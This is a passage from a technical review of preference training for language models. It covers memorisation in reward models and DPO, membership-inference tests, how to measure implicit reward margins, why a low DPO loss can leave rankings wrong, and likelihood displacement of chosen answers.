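The most detailed measurements of memorisation in preference training come from explicit reward models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. The English part of the Community Alignment dataset has 137,000 pairs, with all the answers written by one model.

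For each dataset they drew 25 subsets and trained a reward model on each, starting from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5. They split the data by user, so that a model never trained on a person whose pairs it would later face as new. The memorisation score of a pair is then a difference between two averages:

$$\text{memorisation}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in training set}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair left out}\big]$$

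A pair that the models classify correctly whether or not they were trained on it has a memorisation score near zero, however low its training loss. Most pairs in both datasets were of this kind, and few had high scores.

Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for longer than needed, running three epochs (passes through the data). Validation accuracy fell from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on PRISM, and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the same pairs were repeated. The drops continued in five runs of ten epochs each, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models had memorised all the data.

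Their analysis of which pairs the models memorised suggests that one run can include both memorised pairs and pairs that were easy to tell apart. The models learned to favour longer and more complex answers, and this rule carried over to unseen pairs. When the chosen answer was shorter, they tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. In PRISM, they also learned which of the 21 language models people liked, and had to memorise the cases where a less popular model won. A low training loss on such data would come from both a shortcut that covers most pairs and memorisation of the exceptions.

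Surprisingly, pairs with a large difference in human ratings were among the most heavily memorised, though they should be easy to tell apart. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because the models widened margins on clear-cut training pairs without recognising similar new pairs. For PRISM, the training objective included the rating difference, which may explain part of the effect.

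It is uncertain how much of this applies to DPO, which Verhoeven and colleagues leave to future work. Their reward models minimise the same logistic loss on a difference between two scores, so the incentive to widen margins is similar. But a reward model has a separate output for its score, while DPO can change the score only by changing token probabilities. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained small adapters, which according to earlier work memorise less than full fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching scores, but no larger model has been tested in the same way. Individual scores are also noisy, because each pair had only five held-out runs.

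### Membership tests on DPO models

Privacy research provides direct evidence on DPO. A membership-inference test is meant to detect whether a given example was in a model's training data, which is possible only if the model treats training examples differently from comparable new ones. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test for preference pairs. It divides the policy's probability for each answer by the reference model's, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's to score the pair. This score is close to the reward margin, but it uses the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms.

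The result is an AUROC, the probability that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair from outside the training set. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The models are old, from GPT-2 up to Mistral 7B, and were trained with adapters. The comparison models were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF.

| Model and training pairs | AUROC after DPO | AUROC after PPO |
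|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B, film-review sentiment | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 (smallest), film-review sentiment | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On Stack Exchange, where the label depends on which answer got more votes, the test nearly always distinguished DPO's training pairs from new ones. It found almost no sign of the pairs in the PPO model, which makes sense because the PPO policy trains on its own samples and only the reward model trains on the pairs. The low PPO figure also makes it less likely that the test was only detecting a difference between the two sets of questions.

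The film-review pairs, by contrast, were easy to tell apart because the chosen text is the one with positive sentiment. Mistral 7B passed 90% accuracy within the first fifth of an epoch, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from pairs it had not yet trained on, and the membership test afterwards was close to chance. The test found stronger signs of memorisation in the smallest GPT-2 on the same data. Feng and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation because they generalise better on simple tasks.

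A model can apply a good rule to every pair and still have wider margins on the ones it trained on, so an AUROC of 0.93 doesn't mean that the model ranks new pairs badly. A reward model gave the Mistral model's generated answers a higher average score after DPO (−1.04) than before (−1.95).

### What theory guarantees after a finite number of steps

Since Azar and colleagues' argument concerns the end point of unlimited training, it's natural to ask what DPO has learned earlier on. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, answer this for a simplified model. Each answer is a single token, only the last layer of the network changes, and training takes infinitely small steps. For a new prompt $\tilde x$, the reward margin $\tilde r$ then changes according to

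$$\tau\frac{d\tilde r}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,(\tilde y_w-\tilde y_l)^{\!\top}(y_{w,i}-y_{l,i})\;g(\tilde x)^{\!\top}g(x_i)$$

The $y$ vectors indicate which token is the chosen or rejected answer, $g(x)$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt, $r_i$ is the margin of training pair $i$, and $\tau$ sets the speed. A training pair therefore changes the margin of a new pair only if the two share an answer token and have overlapping representations, so generalisation in this model comes from similar training pairs.

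To get a guarantee, Im and Li assume that prompts fall into $K$ pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as being risk-averse or risk-seeking. The clusters are narrow Gaussians around directions at right angles to one another, with $Q$ training examples in each. Everything in a cluster has the same correct answer, so there is no label noise. Under further conditions on the width of the clusters and on how many of them share an answer, two things hold with high probability at a certain time in training. Every training pair has a margin between 0.027 and 1.10, and the share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less is at most

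$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This is reassuring about the early phase of DPO, but not about a run with a loss of 3e-5, because the margins in the theorem correspond to losses between 0.29 and 0.68, at least about 10,000 times higher. The simplified bound is also very loose. Even with a single concept, it drops below 100% only when each cluster has more than about 5.6 billion examples, though Im and Li derive a tighter version in their appendix. The theory also assumes noise-free labels, so it doesn't cover what happens when a model starts fitting wrong ones.

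Their experiments support the qualitative picture. They fine-tuned all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on yes-or-no questions about 1 to 16 personality traits. When the questions covered more traits, reward margins grew more slowly on both training statements and new ones.

### Controls that separate the two explanations

The easiest check uses the existing training log. During the first epoch, the trainer computes the loss on each batch before updating on it, so the first-epoch loss measures performance on pairs the model has not yet trained on. If the loss reaches 3e-5 before the first epoch ends, the pairs were easy to tell apart. If it levels off at 0.5 and then drops at the start of the second and third epochs, as it did for Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models, the later gains probably come from memorisation. A plot of the loss with the epoch boundaries marked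 is usually enough to see this.

If the dataset contains duplicates, low loss in the first epoch is not reliable evidence that the pairs were easy to tell apart, because a repeated pair is no longer new when it comes up again. Exact copies are easy to find, but partial repeats are more common. When a labeller picks the best of four answers, the dataset typically gets three pairs with the same prompt and the same chosen answer, and the model can learn from the first pair that this answer is preferred. A test for memorisation is therefore more reliable with only one pair per prompt, or at least with all pairs from a prompt in the same part of a split, and after a search for near-copies by text similarity. Two identical pairs with opposite labels have a combined loss of at least 1.39 whatever the model does, so an average loss of 3e-5 over 260,000 pairs means there can be at most five such contradictions.

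Retraining with shuffled labels measures how much the model can memorise. For every pair, the experimenter flips a coin to decide which answer to call chosen, and keeps the pairs, $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps the same. No feature of the answers can now predict the labels. If the loss still falls to around 3e-5, this model and schedule can memorise the entire dataset, and the low loss of the original run is no evidence that the pairs had anything in common. The model may still have used a general rule in the original run if one was available. If the shuffled run stays near 0.69, the original run must have relied on real regularities.

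A lighter version needs only one extra run. The experimenter swaps the labels on a random 1% of otherwise cleanly labelled pairs and logs their loss separately. A model that used only shared features couldn't tell the swapped pairs from the rest, so its average loss over all pairs couldn't go below 0.056, the minimum for 99% agreement. If the average reaches 3e-5, the model has memorised the swapped pairs, though it may still be using a shared feature for the other 99%.

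To find out whether such a feature exists, one can train a limited classifier on the same labels. It is given only the differences between the two answers in surface features such as length, number of headings and list items, punctuation and stock phrases, and never the prompt. Its accuracy on pairs outside its training set shows how well these features predict which answer was preferred. If the accuracy is 99.9%, the policy could have reached a very low loss without learning anything about whether an answer fits the question, but if it is 65%, these features can't explain the loss. A small language model given both full answers but not the prompt would be a somewhat stronger classifier, and would probably do very well on pairs from a large and a small Qwen model.

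An accurate surface classifier proves only that a shortcut was available, not that the policy learned it. The test is to measure reward margins on new pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as pairs with a shorter chosen answer when the dataset mostly favours long ones. If these pairs have negative margins while the other new pairs have large positive ones, the policy is relying on length.

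To test for memorisation, one can reword both answers, keeping their meaning and approximate length, and recompute the reward margin. If the margin falls from 10 to nearly zero, it depended on the exact wording. Feng and colleagues describe a similar membership test, which compares a model's score for a text with its scores for reworded "neighbours". On the chosen Stack Exchange answers, it reached an AUROC of only 0.60 for one Mistral 7B model, against 0.80 for their own comparison with a reference model, so a small drop is weak evidence. If the same language model rewords both answers, it also gives them the same style, which will shrink the margin even if the policy had learned a general stylistic rule. Rewording some pairs from outside the training set in the same way guards against this, since only the extra drop on training pairs points to memorisation.

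With enough computing time, you can measure memorisation in DPO much as Verhoeven and colleagues did for reward models. The minimal design is two runs, each on a different random half of the prompts. Every pair then has one margin from a policy that trained on it and one from a policy that didn't. Margins of 10.4 and 9 would mean the pair was easy to tell apart, while 10.4 and 0.2 would mean the first policy had memorised it. Two runs give noisy values for single pairs, but the averages over 10,000 pairs are reliable enough to show whether most of the dataset was memorised or easy.

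## How should implicit reward margins be measured?

Comparing reward margins between models or datasets requires measuring them the same way each time. A training log mixes margins computed with different model weights, so each measurement has to use one saved checkpoint and the reference model on a fixed set of preference pairs.

Papers also differ on whether the margin includes $\beta$. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses "preference margin" for the log-ratio gap and "scaled preference margin" for the gap times $\beta$. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses "implicit reward margin" for the gap without $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same model can therefore have a margin of 104 in one paper and 10.4 in another. Anyone who publishes a margin should give $\beta$ and say whether the number includes it.

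### A measurement protocol

1. Use one set of weights for every pair, with dropout off in both models. Note whether the pairs come from the training set.
2. Load the exact reference model from training. If the reference changed during the run, measure against the original starting checkpoint as well.
3. Format the prompts with the chat template from training, which is the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Hugging Face's trainer applies it automatically to conversational data, but a separate evaluation script may not.
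4. Count only the answer's tokens, and treat the end-of-answer token as training did. Prompt tokens cancel in the margin, but they don't cancel in the chosen and rejected rewards, which the report should list separately.
5. Turn truncation off, or count the pairs it affects.
6. Compute the logarithms and the sums in 32-bit precision.
7. For each answer, save the number of tokens and the summed log-probability under each model. All the other quantities, including per-token averages, follow from these.

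Two quick tests catch most mistakes. Loading the reference model as the policy should give a margin of zero on every pair. Repeating the measurement with a different batch size shows how much of a margin is numerical noise.

Step 2 can be hard to follow for models that someone else trained. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models that also covers DPO models, notes that some developers don't clearly document which reference they used. Ten DPO models scored clearly worse on the benchmark without their reference. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same effect for models trained on four preference datasets, with Tulu 2 13B as the reference. They picked the better answer in 57.5% to 62.1% of cases with the reference and in 44.6% to 54.4% without it. Leaving out the reference means scoring answers by the policy's own probabilities, which does not approximate the implicit reward.

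Leaving out $\beta$ is less serious. *RMGAP* (2026), another reward-model benchmark, scores a DPO model by its summed log-ratios against the supervised fine-tuned reference, without multiplying by $\beta$. Since $\beta$ is positive, this changes the size of each margin but not its sign, so reward accuracy stays the same.

### What to report

A report of the margin should also include the chosen and rejected rewards. A margin of 10.4 can come from rewards of 5.2 and −5.2, or from −20 and −30.4. In the second case, both answers have become far less probable. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen answers more likely.

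An average margin can hide a group of pairs on which the model learned nothing. Suppose a model trained on Olmo 3's preference data had a margin of 15 on 250,000 pairs and zero on the 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The average would still be 14.4, but the 1st percentile would be zero, and a breakdown by source would show where the problem is. A histogram with the minimum and the 1st, 5th and 50th percentiles takes little extra work once the margins are saved.

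Margins also need to be broken down by length, because summed log-probabilities grow in magnitude with the number of tokens. If a policy lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.3 nats relative to the reference, an 80-token answer loses 24 nats and a 200-token answer loses 60. When the longer answer is the rejected one, the log-ratio gap is 36 nats and the margin at $\beta=0.1$ is 3.6, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. Grouping pairs by the difference in length between their two answers reveals this length effect, as does the average log-ratio per token, which in this example is −0.3 for both answers.

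For comparisons between runs with different values of $\beta$, the log-ratio gap is the better number, because it leaves $\beta$ out.

### One pair at β = 0.1

Suppose the measurement gives these log-probabilities, in nats, for one pair:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −260 | −100 | −160 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −270 | −214 | −56 |
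| Change (log-ratio) | −10 | −114 | 104 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | −1.0 | −11.4 | 10.4 |

The reward margin is 10.4, so the loss is $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The pair is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy, because the policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 56 nats higher than the chosen one's, which makes it about $10^{24}$ times as likely.

The two measures differ because the reference model gave the rejected answer a log-probability 160 nats higher than the chosen answer's. Training reduced that gap by 104 nats, which is a very large change, but 56 remain. The chosen answer is also about 22,000 times less likely than before training, and the loss is low only because the rejected answer's probability fell much further.

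Whether the policy ranks the two answers correctly can depend on how length is treated. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 80, the reference averaged −1.30 nats per token on the chosen answer and −1.25 on the rejected one. The policy averages −1.35 and −2.68. The reference therefore ranked the rejected answer slightly higher per token, and training reversed that ranking. If both answers had 160 tokens, the policy's ranking would be wrong by both total and per-token log-probability.

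### How low must the loss go to correct a ranking?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out exactly when a low loss on a pair implies a correct ranking. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability that a model gives the chosen answer minus the one it gives the rejected answer. The reward margin is then

$$m=\beta\,(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

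Let $c=-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the number of nats by which the reference favours the rejected answer. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $\delta_\theta\ge 0$, which is the same condition as $m\ge\beta c$. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, the theorem follows directly:

$$\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ell\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If the reference already ranks the pair correctly, $c$ is zero or negative and any loss up to 0.693 is low enough. The threshold drops quickly as the reference's error grows. At $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.31 for an error of 10 nats and 0.0067 for 50 nats. The pair in the table has an error of 160 nats, so its loss would have to be 1.1e-7, about 270 times lower than its actual loss.

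Setting the loss to 3e-5 and solving for $c$ gives $10.4/\beta$, the largest error that training must have corrected. How many pairs have larger errors depends on the reference model and the data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on a version of UltraFeedback. Judging by the paper's other figures, the mean was probably about 5 nats. The last column below assumes a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, and a loss of exactly 3e-5 on every pair.

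| $\beta$ | Largest reference error corrected at a loss of 3e-5 | Estimated share of pairs still ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 nats | 44% |
| 0.5 | 21 nats | 29% |
| 0.1 | 104 nats | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1,041 nats | almost none |

All four models would have a reward accuracy of 100%. At $\beta=5$, though, the policy would rank the pairs barely better than the reference, which ranks about 46% of them wrongly under the same assumptions. At $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 3e-5 does imply that most rankings are correct. The 1% is the least certain number in the table because it depends on the tail of the distribution, which can be much longer in real data than in a normal curve.

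Chen and colleagues give examples from that tail, measured with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences. In the most extreme example, a user asks about VPN services and says they will check a review site. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of advice, the rejected one is "You're welcome.", and the reference favours the rejected answer by 458 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the trained model ranked it correctly. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the loss on the pair averaged 3.05 over three runs, compared with 0.693 at the start of training. In at least one run, then, training had made the model favour the rejected answer even more strongly than the reference does.

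The limit is tighter for IPO, whose target log-ratio gap is only 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair stays wrongly ranked at zero IPO loss if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this. With the same normal distribution, a perfect IPO fit would leave about 41% of the pairs in the wrong order.

### How often does DPO correct a wrong ranking?

In their 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models of up to about 7 billion parameters on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Most of the preference-tuned models were below 60% on most of the datasets. For two of them, the results include both the DPO model and the supervised fine-tuned model it came from:

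| Dataset | Model | Summed log-probability, before → after DPO | Per-token average, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | Tulu 2 7B | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, test set | Zephyr 7B | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Tulu 2 7B | 23.4% → 23.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | Zephyr 7B | 23.5% → 23.4% | 43.9% → 42.5% |
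| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Tulu 2 7B | 77.8% → 77.7% | 94.3% → 94.4% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Zephyr 7B | 78.9% → 79.6% | 94.3% → 95.1% |

DPO changed each of these figures by at most 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the synthetic dataset was already high before DPO. The table omits two of the six datasets because they have more than two answers per prompt, and a ranking counts as correct only if the whole order is right. Random guessing orders four answers correctly 4% of the time, so low scores on those datasets aren't comparable with 60%.

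These results don't show how well DPO corrected rankings on a model's own training pairs, because many of the models' developers haven't documented their data. To find out, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each. During training, they tracked 1,000 training pairs and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model had ranked the pair correctly and whether the current policy did.

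In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but the policy mostly widened margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long afterward, when the policy was already overfitting.

A run with a loss of 3e-5 on human labels is also far past that point, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to it. At $\beta=0.1$ it will have corrected most of the rankings on its training pairs, as the theorem implies. But such a run has memorised its labels, so those corrections may not carry over to new pairs. Chen and colleagues used a single training dataset and no recent models, but the theorem is algebra and holds for any model trained with the standard DPO loss.

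### DPO as a margin loss with a negative target

There is another way to see why a low loss can leave a ranking wrong. Yang and colleagues show that for very large $\beta$, the DPO loss approaches a hinge loss, which is zero once a score passes a target:

$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta_\theta\big)$$

The target for the policy's $\delta_\theta$ is the reference's $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Losses of this kind normally have a positive target, so reaching it puts the items in the right order. In DPO, the target is negative whenever the reference favours the rejected answer. In the worked example, the target is −160 and the policy's $\delta_\theta$ is −56, which is well above the target but still negative, so the policy still favours the rejected answer.

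Cho, who also co-authored the ranking experiments, had already described this asymmetry in the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*. The policy only has to do slightly better than the reference when the reference ranks a pair wrongly, but has to keep the reference's whole lead when the reference ranks it correctly. Cho suggests giving the reference term its own coefficient. Setting that coefficient to zero would make a low loss impossible without a correct ranking, but would also remove the pull towards the reference.

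The hinge approximation is most accurate when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta=0.1$, the logistic loss keeps pushing the margin up long after the policy passes the target. The approximation is also misleading at the start of training, when the policy sits exactly on the target. At that point, the ordinary DPO loss is 0.693, with half the maximum gradient weight on every pair. Cho wrongly infers from the policy's starting position that the loss begins near zero and produces little learning.

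Yang and colleagues also tested worse reference models. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest with the original labels. The damaged references favoured the rejected answer in 53%, 57% and 60% of pairs. During DPO, the share of pairs with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}<\delta_\theta<0$, where the policy has improved on the reference but still ranks the pair wrongly, rose at first and then fell. Many pairs stayed just below zero. This fits the gradient formula, since at $\beta=0.1$ a pair with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-160$ has a gradient weight of only 1.1e-7 by the time $\delta_\theta$ reaches zero.

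They draw a stronger conclusion from the theory, which is that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the best RLHF policy ranks every chosen answer above the rejected one. This seems to mix up two issues. If people disagree in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, then RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, as Chen and colleagues prove:

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

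Here $p$ is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. The formula holds whether $\delta^*$ is positive or negative. DPO doesn't follow it when having only one label per pair leaves the loss with no finite optimum, which happens even with a good reference model.

For the worked pair with $p=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is −138. The policy, at −56, has moved 82 nats too far and still ranks the pair wrongly. The objective includes staying close to the reference, which misranks this pair by 160 nats, so a correct ranking would be optimal only if fewer than about one person in nine million preferred the rejected answer, which is unrealistic. A wrong ranking therefore doesn't prove that training failed at its stated objective.

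The same formula affects another of Yang and colleagues' findings, that the best RLHF policy would rank 45.5% of their pairs wrongly at $\beta=0.1$. They calculate that the rewards shift $\delta$ by only 0.20 nats on average, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or people preferring the chosen answer 50.5% of the time. If 75% of people preferred the chosen answer, the shift would be 11 nats, and with the normal distribution used above, the share of pairs ranked wrongly would drop to about 37%, which is still large.

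### Is ranking accuracy worth measuring?

The main objection to ranking accuracy is that it depends heavily on answer length. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and chosen answers are usually longer. When answers in the Stanford Human Preferences test set are ranked by total probability, all the models that Chen and colleagues list have an accuracy between 23.1% and 24.8%, and the smallest GPT-2 does as well as 7-billion-parameter chat models. Such similar scores from such different models probably reflect which answer is shorter more than anything the models have learned.

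Per-token averages remove much of this effect, but they don't measure how likely the model is to generate an answer. A model generates text according to its ordinary token probabilities, and Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised distribution. However, *SimPO* (2024), which proposes training on average log-probability without a reference model, notes that averages are already a standard way to rank candidates in beam search and multiple-choice tests. Reporting both sums and averages is safest, because if a pair changes order between them, as the 200-token and 80-token answers above do, its ranking depends on length.

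Even when two fixed texts are the same length, how a model ranks them is weak evidence of what it will write. When a user asks for advice, the model could write thousands of good paragraphs, each with a tiny probability. A stock reply such as "You're welcome." has only a few common wordings, so it can easily be more likely than any one of those paragraphs even if the model nearly always gives advice. Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and in their experiments ranking accuracy and win rate stopped rising together as training went on.

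An experiment by Yang and colleagues also suggests that enforcing correct rankings isn't enough. They replaced every negative $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero before computing the DPO loss, so that a low loss would require the right order. The resulting model had a win rate of 17.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, compared with 28.4% for their own method. Their method adds an adjustable margin for each pair. They didn't include an ordinary DPO model in the comparison, so we can't tell whether the replacement did any harm.

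Ranking accuracy is still useful for interpreting a reward accuracy of 100% when it compares the reference and the policy on the same pairs. The answer lengths are then identical before and after training, so any change in ranking must come from the model. The four groups that Chen and colleagues used are a good way to report these changes, because overall accuracy can stay the same while hundreds of pairs change order in each direction. Repeating the count on pairs whose answers differ in length by less than, say, 10% shows whether the result depends on the long answers.

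## Why can chosen answers become less likely while the loss falls?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. In the worked pair above, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10 nats and the rejected answer's by 114.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in both the training loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers between the start and end of a run. Some papers use the term more loosely. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, applies it to a standard DPO run in which the chosen reward rose early, then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. A chosen reward of +2 means that the chosen answers were still more likely than under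 the reference model, so this run doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition if the reference was the starting checkpoint.

The log-probability of chosen answers also often falls below its starting value. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers decreasing in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both also fell on test pairs, so the effect isn't limited to pairs the model has trained on.

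### How one update can lower both answers

Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small gradient-descent step on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\|g_+\|^2-g_+\!\cdot g_-\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-)=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(g_+\!\cdot g_--\|g_-\|^2\big)$$

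Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $\|g_+-g_-\|^2$ in the brackets, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore never narrows the margin. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ is larger than $\|g_+\|^2$. The dot product is large when the same parameter changes would make both answers more likely, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one.

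Suppose $g_+$ has length 1, $g_-$ has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Their dot product is then 1.5. Leaving out the common factor, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected answer's by −7.5, so the margin grows by 7.

The chosen answer can become less likely in this way only if $g_-$ has a larger norm than $g_+$. Longer answers tend to have larger gradients because they contribute more terms. Improbable tokens also have larger gradients at the output layer than tokens the model already predicts with 99% probability, so supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers tends to shrink $g_+$, and DPO tends to enlarge $g_-$ as it makes the rejected tokens less likely.

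This may be why the probability of a chosen answer often keeps falling once it has started to fall. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with $\beta=0.01$. Of the chosen answers that had become less likely after the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later epoch.

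Training on other pairs can lower a chosen answer's probability further. This can clearly happen when the same answer is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. Razin and colleagues show, for one-token answers, that it can also happen without such a conflict. Suppose "Yes" is the chosen answer to one prompt. Training on a pair that prefers "Sure" to "Maybe" for another prompt can lower the probability of "Yes" for the first prompt if the model gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" there.

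### Training "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

When a one-token answer loses probability, other tokens must gain it. Razin and colleagues examined which tokens gain by running DPO on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, taken from a set about whether the ends justify the means. They first gave the models one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, then 100 steps of DPO on one of those prompts with $\beta=0.1$. They repeated this with ten prompts per configuration and kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step.

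| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

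The falls in the table are the largest between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so they don't describe the final models. In OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, the well-known shift towards "Yes" did occur, but it was temporary. "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5 and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs. By step 25, however, the model had gone back to a negative answer, and most of the probability was on "no" and "No" with a leading space, which are separate tokens from the "No" in the training pair. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where "No" itself gained 0.82 on average by step 5 and tokens meaning yes were among the top three gainers in only a few of the ten runs.

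This can happen because of how a language model scores tokens. Its last layer takes a hidden vector $h$, which represents the text so far, and gives each token $z$ the score $W_z\cdot h$, where $W_z$ is that token's vector. A DPO step on this pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$, and every other token's score changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with that direction. The subtraction cancels whatever the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common.

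In an example with invented vectors, the first coordinate stands for how negative a word is and the second for how plain it is, so the update direction is (−0.5, 1).

| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 85% | +0.50 | −0.04 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | 5% | −0.75 | −1.29 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 10% | +1.50 | +0.96 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so training the model to prefer "No" moves $h$ away from negation and towards plainness. "Yes" is plain and not negative, so its score rises most. The score of "No" also rises, but by less than the probability-weighted average, so its probability falls. In the real models, Razin and colleagues found that the part of the difference vector at right angles to the chosen token's vector was always larger than the part along it, so unrelated or opposite words can gain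 substantially.

The example leaves out the change in the token vectors, which always pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ were fixed and only the token vectors changed, training on a single one-token pair could never make the chosen token less likely. They use this result against a rival explanation by Ren and Sutherland, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token moves most of its probability to the token that is already most likely. Ren and Sutherland analysed a model with a fixed $h$, where the upward push on the chosen token outweighs any squeezing. Squeezing may still describe where probability ends up in practice. In the Pythia model of *Gradient-Gated DPO*, probability concentrated on outputs that the model was already confident about, while both answers in the pair became less likely.

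A single long answer can lose only a tiny amount of probability. The fall still matters because the same parameter changes affect thousands of similar answers, which together can make up much of what the model writes. Razin and colleagues consider it difficult to predict in general which long answers will gain probability, so finding out requires sampling from the model.

### A similarity score for preference pairs

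For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to the hidden vectors at every position. This leads to their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=S_+\!\cdot S_--\|S_+\|^2$$

$S_+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $S_-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The formula has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer to become less likely, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To get this formula from their theorem, they replaced a set of coefficients with 1, because on average over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

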